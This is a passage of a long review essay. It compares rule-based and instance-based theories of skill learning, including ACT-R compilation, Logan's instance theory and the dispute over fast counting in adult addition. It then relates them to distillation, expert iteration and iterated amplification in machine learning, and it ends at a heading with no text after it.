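A compiled rule can also be broader than it should be. Suppose a player of the air traffic game successfully lands a DC-10 on the short runway and stores the experience in declarative memory. When she later has to land another DC-10, she uses two general rules, one to recall a success in a similar situation and one to repeat what she did then. If these rules merge, the new rule includes details of the remembered landing: IF the plane to land is a DC-10, THEN choose the short runway.

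In the game, a DC-10 can use the short runway only in certain weather and ground conditions. The rule includes none of these conditions, so the player will sometimes break the game's rules and lose points. Taatgen and Lee attribute the mistake to her strategy of copying old experiences, not to production compilation. That seems fair, because a player relying on the memory itself could make the same mistake. But compilation could make the mistake harder to catch, because the rule lets her act without recalling the earlier landing, when she might also have remembered that the wind was calm that day.

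The DC-10 rule also shows how an instance can become a rule. The player starts with a memory of one past solution, as in Logan's theory, and ends with a rule that replaces remembering it. Similarly, a person who keeps remembering that A + 2 = C could acquire a rule that gives C as the answer to A + 2. By then she would have solved the same problem by counting, by remembering and by applying a rule.

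Such a narrow rule still differs from a set of instances in several ways:

- The rule works only from the problem to the answer. Someone who remembers that 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 might also use the memory to fill in the gap in 1 + 2 + _ = 6, though experiments disagree about how well people can do this.
- A person can go on using the rule after she has forgotten the fact that went into it. Since applying the rule requires no retrieval, she can also use her memory for something else at the same moment.
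- Separate instances let her estimate how often she has met a problem, as the people in Logan's fifth experiment could. A rule keeps no record of individual occasions.
- A similar problem can bring back an instance that does not quite match it. The rule applies only if its conditions match exactly.
- Racing instances make the average and the spread of response times fall together. A single rule has no copies to race against.

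These differences are hard to use as tests because ACT-R keeps a memory when it forms a rule. Good memory for past encounters therefore shows only that a person has stored instances, not that she uses them to answer.

### How the task decides between rules and instances

If people can learn both examples and rules, a useful theory has to predict which they will rely on. Taatgen and Wallach (2002), in *Whether Skill Acquisition is Rule or Instance Based*, proposed that the two kinds of learning compete and that whichever improves performance more comes to dominate. Memorising answers works well when there are few different problems, while rules are better when there are many and the pattern behind them is easy to see. They tested this idea with two tasks, one in which the rule is nearly impossible to find and one in which the experimenters explain it.

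In the first task, Sugar Factory, people decide how many workers to hire on each of a series of trials, and try to keep production at 9,000 tons. They don't know that the computer uses this formula:

S(now) = 2W − S(before) + e

S is production in thousands of tons and W is the number of workers in hundreds. Both range from 1 to 12, and the computer cuts off anything outside that range. The random term e is −1, 0 or 1. If production was 3,000 tons and the player hires 600 workers, production rises to about 12 − 3 = 9 thousand tons, which is the target. If she keeps 600 workers, it falls back to about 12 − 9 = 3 thousand tons. The right decision depends on the previous result, and the random term makes that dependence harder to notice.

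Forty students took part. Half ran the factory for 40 trials, while the other half each watched a recording of another student's trials. Then everyone ran it for 40 trials. Those who had run it before hit the target 10.2 times on average, and those who had only watched hit it 9.5 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Guessing would give about 5 hits. Being able to try out ideas about how the factory worked had evidently given students little advantage over watching someone else's trials.

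The students then saw changes in production and had to choose the number of workers that would have caused them. They were right about 31% of the time for changes they had seen before and about 21% for new ones. Someone who had worked out the formula should have done equally well on both.

Taatgen and Wallach's model of the task stores every trial and looks for a past one that resembles the present situation. It scores each memory by how active it is and subtracts a penalty for every mismatch, equal to

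M × (1 − similarity)

M is a constant, and the similarity of two numbers is the smaller divided by the larger. Suppose production is now 2,000 tons and the target is 9,000. A memory in which 500 workers raised production from 1,000 tons to 8,000 has a similarity of 1/2 for the starting point and 8/9 for the result, so its total penalty is about 0.61M. If the memory is active enough, the model will still retrieve it and hire 500 workers. The formula then gives 8,000 tons, or 9,000 with luck.

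This model hit the target about as often as the students did, and it did better on old questions than on new ones. There is good evidence that people relied on particular cases and that near matches helped them. The evidence is less informative about automaticity, because the experiment measured whether people chose well, not whether they came to choose quickly and without effort. Taatgen and Wallach compared their model only with another instance model, by Dienes and Fahey.

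Their second task was the one with the sports. Here the experimenters tell people that there are rules, and the rules are easy to state. Taatgen and Wallach built a model that can use any of the four methods that Anderson and colleagues had proposed:

| Method | Time it takes | What the learner needs for each relation |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy with the memorised sentence | High | Nothing more |
| Rule that she states to herself | Medium | One stated rule |
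| Production rule | Low | Two production rules for each direction |
| Remembered answer | Very low | Seven to nine remembered answers |

Recalling answers is the fastest method, but it needs the most practice before it covers every case. In the model, memories of answers also fade overnight. Rules fade less because there are fewer of them and each is used more. The model therefore uses rules more at the start of a new day and returns to recalling answers as the day goes on.

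Taatgen and Wallach set the model's parameters using Anderson and Fincham's 1994 data. In that experiment, people practised four of the eight sports in one direction for three days. On the fourth day they answered questions about all eight in both directions. They took 8.9 seconds on practised sports in the usual direction, 10.9 seconds in the opposite direction and 13 seconds on the other four sports. So about half of the advantage of practice remained when the direction changed. Neither one-way production rules nor one-way memories can explain that half. A rule that people can state to themselves would explain it, since they can use it both ways. The model's times were 8.4, 9.3 and 16 seconds, which are in the right order but too short for reversed questions and too long for the unpractised sports.

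Taatgen and Wallach then applied the model, without further adjustment, to two of the experiments from 1997. It was somewhat too slow, and it exaggerated the difference between directions in one of them. But it correctly predicted that this difference would shrink on the fifth day of the other experiment, as people came to rely more on remembered answers. This is more impressive than fitting the 1994 data, because they could not have tuned the model to produce this result without also changing its other predictions.

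Their principle explains much of the earlier dispute. Logan's alphabet problems were repeated, so memorising the answers was worthwhile, whereas people who edit text gain more from learning a method. The principle is harder to apply in advance, because a researcher has to estimate how difficult a rule is to find and how many repetitions people need before they can rely on memory. In the model, a learner also has to choose to work out a stated rule, and Taatgen and Wallach expected some people to do so much sooner than others.

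### Three phases of practice

In 2016 Caitlin Tenison and Anderson introduced a way to detect changes of method from a person's response times on a single problem. They used a hidden Markov model, which infers a sequence of unobservable states from observable data. Here the states are phases of learning, and the data are the response times on each trial. Response times fall gradually along a power function within a phase, then drop abruptly when the person moves to the next one.

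Their studies pointed to three phases. People calculated the answer in the first and remembered it in the second and third. Tenison and Anderson (2017), in *The impact of practice frequency on learning and retention*, found three phases again with 35 online participants. They taught people an invented operation that adds a run of descending numbers, so that 8$4 means 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 = 26. Each person practised sixteen problems in ten blocks. Some problems came up once in each block and others two, three or four times, so by the end people had seen each problem 10 to 40 times.

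Tenison and Anderson fitted models with one to five phases, penalising extra parameters and checking how well each model predicted the times of a person whose data they had left out. The three-phase model worked best at all four levels of practice. This result favours neither Logan's single smooth curve, which corresponds roughly to a one-phase model, nor Rickard's switch from calculating to remembering, which corresponds roughly to a two-phase model.

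For the problems that people practised most, the model's estimated time was about 8.1 seconds on the first trial of the first phase. The time fell to about 5.9 seconds over that phase, which lasted 14 trials on average. It then dropped to 3.3 seconds, fell gradually to about 2.4 over the next 13 trials, and dropped again to 1.6. By these estimates, gradual improvement accounts for nearly half of the total gain, and the two drops for the rest. The gradual gain in the first phase suggests that people get faster at calculating before they stop calculating, though they may have become faster only at the particular sums they kept repeating.

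The number of terms to add affected people's times in the first phase but not in the other two, which supports the view that they stopped calculating after the first. This result does not explain why there is a third phase. In ACT-R, people in the second phase still have to retrieve the answer from declarative memory, but by the third, production compilation has created a rule that leads directly from seeing 8$4 to typing 26. If this account is right, the single-step retrieval that Logan called automatic is only a middle stage, which people move beyond with enough practice.

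Response times alone are weak evidence for this interpretation, since a person might just get better at retrieving the answer. Tenison, Fincham and Anderson therefore also used brain imaging in 2016, and argued that the behavioural and imaging evidence together fitted a sequence of calculating, remembering and responding directly. This supports three phases, but concluding that the last one consists of a production rule requires a further inference.

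The 2017 experiment also counts against the idea that each encounter adds an equal entrant to the race. Problems that came up four times in each block needed about 14 encounters to reach the second phase, while those that came up once needed fewer than five. The difference nearly disappears when measured in blocks, because the frequent problems took about three and a half blocks and the rare ones a little under five. Fourteen encounters close together therefore had no more effect than about five spread out. Logan could again answer that some encounters leave poorer traces than others.

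Three days later, people solved the problems again. Their speed on a problem depended on which phase they had reached on it by the end of practice. Once Tenison and Anderson accounted for this, the number of times people had practised the problem had no detectable effect. For problems that had reached only the second phase, the number of terms mattered again, so people had probably gone back to calculating some of the answers. It mattered less for problems that had reached the third phase. A rule that no longer needs the remembered fact could explain why these answers lasted better. But the problems that reached the third phase were not a random selection. People may have reached it soonest on the problems they found easiest to remember, and those answers would have lasted better anyway.

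## 2013 to 2026, the dispute over fast counting in addition

Tenison and Anderson's participants seemed to stop calculating once the number of terms no longer affected their response times. Adults take slightly longer over 4 + 2 than over 2 + 1, so by the same test they may never have stopped counting in ordinary addition, although most psychologists assume that everyone knows both answers by heart.

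Groen and Parkman measured this effect in 1972. First graders took about 410 milliseconds longer for each extra unit in the smaller number, which suggests that they start from the larger number and count on. In adults the difference was only 20 milliseconds. Silent recitation takes about 125 milliseconds per item, so Groen and Parkman thought adults could not be counting that fast. They proposed that adults usually remember the answer and count only when memory fails, on about 5% of trials. If counting took 400 milliseconds per step on those trials, it would add 20 milliseconds per step to the average across all trials.

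Later theorists mostly agreed that adults remember the answers, and looked for reasons recall might be slower for larger sums. Children practise larger sums less often and make more mistakes on them, and similar sums may interfere with one another.

### The claim that adults count without noticing

Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013), in *On the problem-size effect in small additions*, argued that adults do count, too fast to be aware of it. They analysed the times of 91 French-speaking students who had added every pair of numbers from 1 to 4, six times each. Some of the best-known earlier studies had only 12 to 20 participants, too few to show the exact pattern. These are the students' average times for unequal numbers, combining both orders:

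| Sum | Total | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 | 3 | 675 ms |
| 1 + 3 | 4 | 691 ms |
| 1 + 4 | 5 | 720 ms |
| 2 + 3 | 5 | 711 ms |
| 2 + 4 | 6 | 758 ms |
| 3 + 4 | 7 | 742 ms |

Times rose by about 20 milliseconds for each unit of the total. Barrouillet and Thevenot thought that theories of memory could not easily explain such a steady rise, and that people were more likely to be moving quickly along a mental number line or a memorised sequence of numbers. Times for sums of two equal numbers, such as 3 + 3, were shorter and rose less. Both sides in the dispute think people remember the answers to these sums.

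The rise isn't perfectly steady, though. The students answered 3 + 4 about 16 milliseconds faster than 2 + 4, although 3 + 4 should take longer whether people count all the way up to the total or count on from the larger number.

The slope was 26 milliseconds in students with poor working memory and 8 in those with good. Barrouillet and Thevenot suggested that better working memory makes each step faster. But at 8 milliseconds a step, the students with good working memory would be counting about fifteen times as fast as people can recite silently, so they can't have been doing ordinary counting slightly faster.

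Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, tested 90 adults on all 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9. They concentrated on the 51 people who said that they almost always remembered the answers to sums of up to 10:

| Type of sum | Example | Extra time per unit of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal numbers, both from 1 to 4 | 4 + 3 | 46 ms |
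| Equal numbers | 3 + 3 | 8 ms |
| A number above 4, plus 1 | 7 + 1 | 7 ms |
| Other unequal sums with totals from 7 to 10 | 6 + 2 | −5 ms (not reliably different from zero) |

The effect disappears just as the numbers get larger, which is odd if larger sums are simply harder to remember. Uittenhove and colleagues concluded that people count when both numbers are 4 or less and remember the answers to other sums.

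They also proposed how the counting might work. To add 3 + 2, a person first holds three tokens in mind, something like dots, and matches them one at a time to 1, 2 and 3. She then holds two tokens in mind and matches them to 4 and 5, so the number of steps equals the total. She can do this only with numbers up to 4 because people can attend to only about four things at once. The steps run so quickly that she notices only the answer and reports having remembered it.

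Ten-year-olds showed a similar pattern, with slower times and a steeper slope. According to *Early Engagement of Parietal Cortex for Subtraction Solving Predicts Longitudinal Gains*, the researchers who tested them took this as a sign that children move from slow counting to fast counting, not to retrieval.

### The sums that each side leaves out

Chen and Campbell (2017), in *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition*, reexamined the 2016 data and disputed the boundary at 4. For sums without a 1, response times rose almost linearly, by 45 milliseconds per unit, as the total increased from 5 to 8. These sums include 2 + 5, 2 + 6 and 3 + 5, which people supposedly answer from memory. For sums with a 1, times rose by 20 milliseconds per unit up to a total of 8. In both groups, times dropped at a total of 9.

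Chen and Campbell left the sums to 9 and 10 out of these lines. Adults are unusually quick with pairs that make 10, and Chen and Campbell thought sums to 9 might benefit from being close to them.

Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) replied in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting* that the boundary disappears only if one drops these sums. In the 2016 data, people were no faster at sums to 10 than at sums to 9. If being close to 10 sped up sums to 9, it should also have sped up sums to 11, but people were much slower at those. They also noted that among sums with a 1, response times rose by 28 milliseconds per unit up to 4 + 1, dropped at 5 + 1 and then went up and down.

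The exclusion matters because the two theories disagree most about the sums to 9 and 10. With those sums included, times stop rising among the larger sums, which is hard to explain if larger sums suffer more interference in memory. Without them, times keep rising past the point where people are supposed to stop counting. Chen and Campbell had some reason to treat the 10s as special, since people in the 2016 study said they remembered them more often than any other unequal sums, but their reason for dropping the 9s is much weaker.

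The counting side also makes choices in its analysis. The main analysis leaves out 39 of the 90 participants and puts sums such as 7 + 1 in a separate group. Without the sums that include a 1, its very small group has only three pairs of numbers: 2 and 3, 2 and 4, and 3 and 4. The 2013 study included no number above 4, so it cannot help locate a boundary. A new experiment that fixed the exclusions in advance would be more convincing than another analysis of the same 51 people.

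Chen and Campbell also compared 1 + 4 with 2 + 3. Both total 5, so they should take the same number of steps, but people in the 2016 study were 48 milliseconds faster at 1 + 4. This is a fair objection to the proposed mechanism, although the students in the 2013 study were 9 milliseconds slower at 1 + 4. It would also be strange for adults to automate counting out both numbers, since children usually give that up for counting on from the larger number.

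A further objection is that Uittenhove and colleagues asked people about their methods only in a later session, after they had solved every sum six times. Someone who worked out 4 + 3 at first might have remembered the answer by then, but her slow early trials would still be in the data. The 51 participants averaged 821 milliseconds on the very small sums, compared with 716 for the students in the 2013 study. A few slow trials could explain both the longer times and some of the slope, as Groen and Parkman had suggested in 1972, but nobody knows how many there were.

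Chen and Campbell also showed that a theory of memory can produce a nearly straight line. In Campbell's 1995 model, seeing one sum also activates others that share a number with it or have an answer of similar size, which compete with it. Large numbers seem more alike than small ones (8 and 9 are harder to tell apart than 2 and 3), so competition increases with the total. The model's retrieval times correlated at 0.96 with people's times on the twelve very small sums.

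That shows that a steady rise does not prove counting. But Chen and Campbell acknowledge that the model did not reproduce people's advantage on sums with a 1, and Thevenot and Barrouillet point out that it wrongly predicts a rise for totals from 7 to 10. Both theories fit the very small sums but have problems elsewhere.

Another argument for counting came from Fayol and Thevenot, who found in 2012 that people add faster if they see the plus sign 150 milliseconds before the numbers. They found no such benefit for multiplication. A person cannot start to remember an answer before she knows the question, so they concluded that people were using the sign to prepare a general procedure. But Chen and Campbell tested 144 adults in 2015 and found the benefit for multiplication too, and for sums of equal numbers. If people remember those answers, seeing the sign early must also help them remember.

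### Practising 4 + 3 and testing 4 + 2

Transfer tests can avoid these arguments about response times. Campbell and Beech reported in 2014 that practice on sums such as 4 + 3 did not speed up sums such as 3 + 2. Practice on some sums with a 0 did speed up other sums with a 0, as expected if people solve them with the rule that adding 0 changes nothing.

This would mean little if practice at counting never transferred, and Logan and Klapp had found hardly any transfer in alphabet arithmetic. Chen and Campbell therefore cite a 2016 alphabet experiment in which Campbell's group did find transfer. Practising B + 3 involves counting through C, D and E, which includes the steps needed for B + 1 and B + 2. Participants were faster at such problems than at problems in an unpractised part of the alphabet.

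*No Transfer of Training in Simple Addition* describes the same test with ordinary numbers. In three experiments, 108 people practised sums such as 4 + 3 and then solved sums such as 4 + 2 and 4 + 1. They were no faster at the new sums, but they clearly got faster when the same sums came up again.

The 2016 alphabet result need not conflict with Logan and Klapp's failure to find transfer to new letters. In the 2016 experiment, people had seen each problem only six times and were still mostly counting when tested. Logan and Klapp tested people after twelve sessions, when they may have been relying on memory. The 2016 problems also involved counting through letters people had just practised, while Logan and Klapp's used new letters.

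But Logan and Klapp had also tested new problems with old letters, and found no benefit either. If people had become faster at moving from D to E while they were still counting, that gain should have shown up later, unless it had faded or their memories of old problems got in the way. The 2016 result suggests that people form something like ACT-R's rules for single counting steps early in practice, even if these rules stop mattering later.

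The lack of transfer in ordinary addition is good evidence that what people gain in a single session is specific to each sum, but weaker evidence that they remember the answers. A beginner at alphabet arithmetic takes around 500 milliseconds per letter, so counting 10% faster saves her 50 milliseconds at every step. Someone who counts in steps of 20 milliseconds would save only 2 milliseconds a step, or 12 in total on 4 + 2, which would be very hard to detect.

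Chen and Campbell reply that people get faster when they repeat a small sum, so there must be room for improvement. That's true, but the speedup could come from remembering the answer they gave a few minutes earlier, which would not help with other sums, regardless of how people normally solve them.

Other evidence favours memory more directly. When Canadian students practise 3 × 4, they become slower at 3 + 4, as if the two facts interfered with each other in memory. Practising problems that people solve by rule, such as adding 0, does not have this effect. Practising sums with a 1 slows the matching multiplications, so people seem to store even those sums as separate facts, although they should be the easiest to count. Chinese adults did not show the effect for small sums of unequal numbers. Campbell's group suggested that these adults might be using fast procedures, but also said that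 the effect can be absent for other reasons.

### The slope without the largest addend

In 2020 the dispute extended to Logan's own evidence. He and Klapp had found a final addend slope of 45 milliseconds, which had seemed too shallow for counting. In *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks Favors Counting over Retrieval Models*, Thevenot, Dewi and colleagues traced the shallow slope to the problems with an addend of 5, which people had come to answer faster than those with an addend of 4. Without the addend-5 problems, the slope was close to the speed of silent recitation, so the participants could still have been counting.

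Thevenot and colleagues repeated the experiment with 19 students and extended it to 25 sessions, so that each student saw every problem 300 times. The slope was much steeper without the 5s:

| Session | Slope with all addends | Slope without the 5s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 472 ms | 536 ms |
| 12 | 163 ms | 286 ms |
| 25 | 108 ms | 217 ms |

Part of the students' advantage on the 5s arose because letters at the end of the range appear in very few equations, so people can learn to recognise them without looking at the whole problem. When Thevenot and colleagues removed the two problems most affected, J + 5 and T + 5, the advantage of the 5s over the 4s in the last session shrank from 144 milliseconds to 92. In a second experiment they used addends of up to 6, and the drop moved to the 6s. This fits what Logan's participants had told him about memorising the hardest problems.

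This is a good reason to stop using the overall slope as a sign of retrieval. The title's claim that the remaining slope favours counting is less clearly justified. Suppose a student still counts at her original 536 milliseconds per letter, but on only 40% of trials, and remembers the answer on the rest. Her average slope would be about 214 milliseconds, almost exactly what Thevenot and colleagues found, even though her counting was no faster. A slope well above zero shows that people still count sometimes, but not whether they count faster or less often.

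Their students were also slower than Logan and Klapp's from the first session on, so they may have needed more practice. Thevenot and colleagues doubted this because the slope did not fall reliably after session 12. But without the 5s it fell by nearly a quarter, and with only 19 people, a real decline of that size could easily miss statistical significance.

These students also did not develop the fast counting that is supposed to explain ordinary addition. After 25 sessions, their slope was still 217 milliseconds, which is slower than silent recitation and several times the 46 milliseconds per unit that adults need for small sums. Thevenot and colleagues think that counting takes years to become automatic, since ten-year-olds who have been adding for about four years still need some 390 milliseconds per step. If they are right, no training experiment of a few weeks could show counting becoming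 automatic.

### People who memorise and people who keep counting

The averages also hide large differences between students. Six of the 19 were "breakers", who at some point became faster at the 5s than at the 4s and stayed that way. Six were "non-breakers", who never did, and whose slope was still 265 milliseconds at the end. The other seven went back and forth. Three of the breakers later showed a drop at the 4s as well, as if they were memorising the problems starting with the hardest.

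Thevenot's group sees this as a problem for the instance theory. People see every problem equally often, so they should have as many traces of A + 2 as of A + 5. Logan's race can explain part of the pattern, because slow counting loses to memory more often than fast counting does, even when the memories are equally good. But it cannot explain why people become faster at the 5s than at the 4s. If memory is equally quick for both and counting is slower for the 5s, the winner should never be faster on average for the 5s, so people must remember the 5s better.

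The main follow-ups came from the same group. Dewi, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2021), in *Do production and verification tasks in arithmetic rely on the same cognitive mechanisms*, asked people to say the answer themselves instead of judging whether an equation was true. They used the problems from the 2020 experiment with addends of up to 6, and analysed the results of 17 people after twelve sessions:

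| | Judging equations | Saying the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Breakers | 7 of 21 | 10 of 17 |
| Non-breakers | 4 of 21 | 2 of 17 |
| Session in which the 6s first became faster than the 5s, on average | 7 | 3 |
| Final slope without the 6s | 236 ms | 165 ms |

Dewi and colleagues emphasise that a slope remained in both versions, and conclude that neither gives evidence of a general shift to retrieval, though they accept that such a shift could have happened without affecting the slopes. Their results also give some support to the retrieval side, because more people memorised in the version that resembles how children learn addition, by producing answers. They suggest that the false answers in the other version, Logan's, interfere with memory for the true ones. If so, Logan's version may have made retrieval look less common than it would be in ordinary learning.

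In a second paper from the same year, *Automatization through Practice*, they questioned another sign of retrieval. Zbrodoff had argued in 1999 that people who check equations by counting should reject A + 5 = E sooner than A + 5 = G, because they can stop at E in the first case but have to go on to F in the second. Her participants rejected equations like the first about 400 milliseconds sooner on the first day. The difference had gone by the thirteenth day, which she took to mean that the participants had stopped counting.

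Dewi and colleagues noticed that on the first day people were quick only when the false answer came two letters too early, as in A + 5 = D. When it was one letter too early, they took longer to reject it than to accept a true equation. People who stop counting at the false answer should be quick in both cases. They may have rejected A + 5 = D without counting, because D is obviously too close to A. This weakens Zbrodoff's argument for a switch to memory, but gives no evidence that people keep counting.

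Dewi and Thevenot (2022), in *Individual Differences in the Evolution of Counting*, gave better evidence by testing transfer separately in the two groups. After twelve sessions of training, people worked on new problems for three more sessions. Non-breakers benefited from their training in the first of these, but breakers benefited only after two. The non-breakers had apparently learned to count faster even on unfamiliar problems, which is inconsistent with Logan's 1988 theory. The delayed benefit in breakers is harder to interpret, because by then they had also practised the new problems.

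An experiment can therefore find strong transfer or almost none depending on who takes part. Logan and Klapp had only eight participants, and if most were memorisers, the average would have shown item-specific learning even if one or two had greatly improved their counting.

### Choosing the quicker method

A recent computational model combines both kinds of learning. It solves each problem by counting or retrieval, whichever is expected to take less time, and its counting also gets faster with practice.

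To illustrate this principle, suppose that remembering an answer currently takes a person 1,800 milliseconds, and that counting takes 1,000 milliseconds plus 300 per letter. Counting is faster for an addend of 2, at 1,600 milliseconds, but slower for an addend of 5, at 2,500. She should therefore count the 2s and remember the 5s, as breakers seem to do. If her counting then speeds up to 150 milliseconds per letter, an addend of 5 takes only 1,750 milliseconds, so she should count the 5s too. Small differences in how quickly people improve at each method could therefore make some of them breakers and others non-breakers.

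A theory in which practice makes people count faster and remember answers more often fits the evidence better than one in which counting never improves or one in which people never stop counting. It also makes the slope even harder to interpret, since both changes reduce it.

### Evidence from brain imaging

Earlier imaging studies seemed to favour retrieval. As people practise arithmetic, activity usually falls in frontal and parietal regions that researchers associate with calculation, and rises in a left-hemisphere region they associate with memory. But *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* (2023) reports that part of the parietal cortex responded more strongly to changes in the size of very small sums as age increased. If children were replacing counting with memory, one might expect size to matter less as they grew up.

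The paper argues that this does not contradict the earlier studies, because most of them examined slow, deliberate calculation rather than very small sums. Some studies trained people on harder problems, and others taught isolated facts that could not be worked out by counting. Asking participants how they found the answer would not have revealed fast counting, since an automatic count would feel the same as remembering.

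That is a reasonable reply, but it removes one of the few ways to show that the theory is wrong. The scans don't reveal separate steps either. Parietal cortex also responds to the size of numbers, so a stronger response to size could mean that older participants have a sharper sense of quantity, whether they count to the answer or remember it.

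## From 2017, distillation and what each account predicts for new inputs

The dispute over addition is hard to settle partly because nobody knows which sums an adult practised as a child, or how often. Engineers who train a neural network, however, can choose every training example and hold others back for a test. A neural network is a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers. During training, a computer gradually changes these numbers until the network's outputs match the answers in a set of examples. In distillation, a slower process supplies those answers, and the distilled model may learn either the process or only its answers.

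### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, used distillation in a loop to train a program to play Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The slow process was a tree search that simulated 10,000 games from the current position, gave more of them to moves that had gone well so far, and played the move it had tried most often. The network proposed a move from the position without simulating any games.

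Anthony and colleagues first trained the network to imitate the search. They then used the network's proposals to direct the search towards promising moves, which made the search stronger. The stronger search supplied better examples for training the next network, and the cycle repeated. They called this expert iteration and compared it to how a player's intuition improves with study and then makes further study more productive.

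After training on 100,000 positions, the network still picked a different move from the search nearly half the time. After training on three more batches of that size, it won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. A search that used this network's proposals won 97% of its games against the original search, while only doubling the number of simulations gave a win rate of 56%.

Most positions in those games were presumably new to the network, so it can't have relied on a list of stored moves. It may have learned to look ahead, or it may have learned only which patterns of stones tend to be good. The results don't show which.

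### Amplification and distillation

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) wanted a similar loop for questions that, unlike who has won a game of Hex, can't be settled by rules and are too hard for a person to answer or even to judge. One example is which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. A person who can't answer this directly may still be able to split it into smaller questions about cost, usefulness and risk.

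They wrote Amplify^H(X) for a person H who answers a question with help from copies of a model X. H thinks of a subquestion, X answers it, and after several of these H combines the answers. This is amplification, because H and the copies of X together can answer harder questions than X can alone. Distillation then trains X to give the combined answer in one step. Ajeya Cotra's exposition, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), puts the whole scheme in one line of code, which the computer repeats:

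A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

Her example is a personal assistant. The first model, A[0], imitates a human assistant. The human then works with many copies of A[0], one finding a time for a meeting, another ordering lunch and another balancing a budget. A[1] learns to do what this team does, the human works with copies of A[1], and the process repeats.

The gain can be very large. If each question splits into three, the model's one-step answer after ten rounds represents a tree with 3¹⁰, or 59,049, questions at the bottom. Nobody works through the whole tree, because each round splits questions only one level and relies on the model for everything below that.

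A person would be too slow to answer all the questions that training requires, so Christiano and colleagues added a second network, H′, that imitates the person. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers some questions with help from X, and the computer records how H splits each question and combines the answers.
2. H′ learns to split and combine as H does.
3. H′ and X together answer many more questions.
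4. X learns to give those answers directly.

At first X answers at random, and H can answer only the questions H can manage without help. Once X has learned those, H can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which X then learns.

### Why the next round depends on what the model learned

In each new round, X has to answer subquestions that H has never worked through, and its answers help produce the next training examples. If X has learned a procedure that works on any question of a certain kind, these answers should be sound. If X has learned only the answers it saw, or how to guess from similar ones, some will be wrong and the next model will learn the mistakes. In Hex, simulated games can expose a bad move because the rules determine the winner. Iterated amplification has no such outside check unless H builds one into the way questions are split.

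Errors can compound quickly when X learns from its own answers. Suppose a question about 32 steps splits into two questions about 16 steps, and X is right about 16 steps 99% of the time. If errors are independent and never cancel out, the combined answer is right 98% of the time. If X then copies these answers perfectly, mistakes included, its accuracy is 96% after the next doubling and about 72% after the fifth. Real training need not go this badly, since X keeps practising the easier questions and may correct its mistakes on them. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a model on its own answers to ever harder problems. The model could extend addition from 16 digits to 100, but in multiplication and mazes its errors built up unless the researchers filtered the answers.

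### The toy tasks of 2018

Christiano and colleagues tried the scheme on five puzzles, with a short hand-written program in place of the person. In each puzzle, the model received a set of facts and a question about them. In the largest version of the first puzzle, the facts described a way of shuffling 64 items, and the question was where a given item would end up after up to 63 shuffles.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Times the program had to be used |
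|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffle | Where is this item after k shuffles? | Find where it is halfway, then go the same distance again | 7,000 |
| Chained definitions | What is the value of x? | Find the two variables that define x, then combine them | 6,000 |
| Connected groups | What is the label of the group that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for its label | 20,000 |
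| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first stop, then ask how far it is from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do all entries matching a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

Training began with puzzles of size 8. Whenever X could predict at least 85% of the answers in its current training data, the size increased, up to a maximum of 64. X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as an identical network trained on correct answers, though amplification needed about twice as much computation per question. The comparison network needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used the hand-written program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task.

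This result was encouraging because errors might have piled up from the start. Accuracy dropped a little at each level, as expected when a harder question depends on several easier answers, but training mostly made up for it. The shortest-path program also checked that the first stop X gave was next to the starting point, and returned no distance if it wasn't.

The tasks do not test the scheme's main assumptions, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged. No human took part, so the results don't show whether people can split up real problems, or whether a network could learn to imitate them doing so. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes the tasks as having direct solutions "which we pretend we don't know", so the researchers could check every answer. That would be impossible in the cases the scheme is meant for.

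The experiments also provide little evidence about unfamiliar questions. The test puzzles were new but no larger than those in training, and the researchers had chosen the training questions so that every subquestion was reasonably likely to be among them. They noted that in a realistic case the designer would have to ensure this coverage.

The results show that X can't have memorised the answers, because there are about 10⁸⁹ ways to shuffle 64 items. But it may not have followed the program's steps either. Christiano and colleagues expected that it usually would not, and that it might use rules of thumb that deal with the whole problem at once. They considered this an advantage, because solving a problem in separate pieces can be very inefficient.

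### Four things a distilled model may have learned

Suppose a distilled model gives the right answer to every question in its training data. There are at least four explanations.

If the distilled model has learned a table of answers, it has stored the answer to each training question and has no basis for answering any other. This is Logan's strict 1988 theory without the algorithm. A set of narrow ACT-R rules, each giving the answer to one problem, would behave the same way.

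**Interpolation among similar cases.** The model answers a new question by blending the answers to similar training questions. Nosofsky and Palmeri's random walk model and Taatgen and Wallach's model of the sugar factory both work this way.

In the amplified procedure, the model carries out the steps of the slow process internally, perhaps with some merged. This matches Anderson's view that practice turns a method into a faster version of itself. In one variant, the steps stay the same but run much faster, as in the claim that adults still count when they do simple addition.

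**The model has found a different general method** that gives the same answers on the training data. It may work for many new questions but fail on those where the two methods give different answers. None of the main psychological theories describes exactly this, though Logan's participants did something similar when they used the 5s as landmarks for the 4s.

The boundaries are not sharp. Even a procedure needs some memorised facts. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Case-Based or Rule-Based* that someone who adds column by column has to know the sums of single digits. But a hundred such sums are enough for numbers of any length. A model may also use a table for some questions and a procedure for others, as people seem to.

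The amplified procedure may be impossible to distil in full, because a network does a limited amount of computation per answer, while the tree of subquestions can grow exponentially. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, give the example of multiplying large numbers, which a small network can't learn to do in one step even from correct answers. In such cases, a model that does well on its training data must be using a method other than the full procedure.

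### A model with nothing to fall back on

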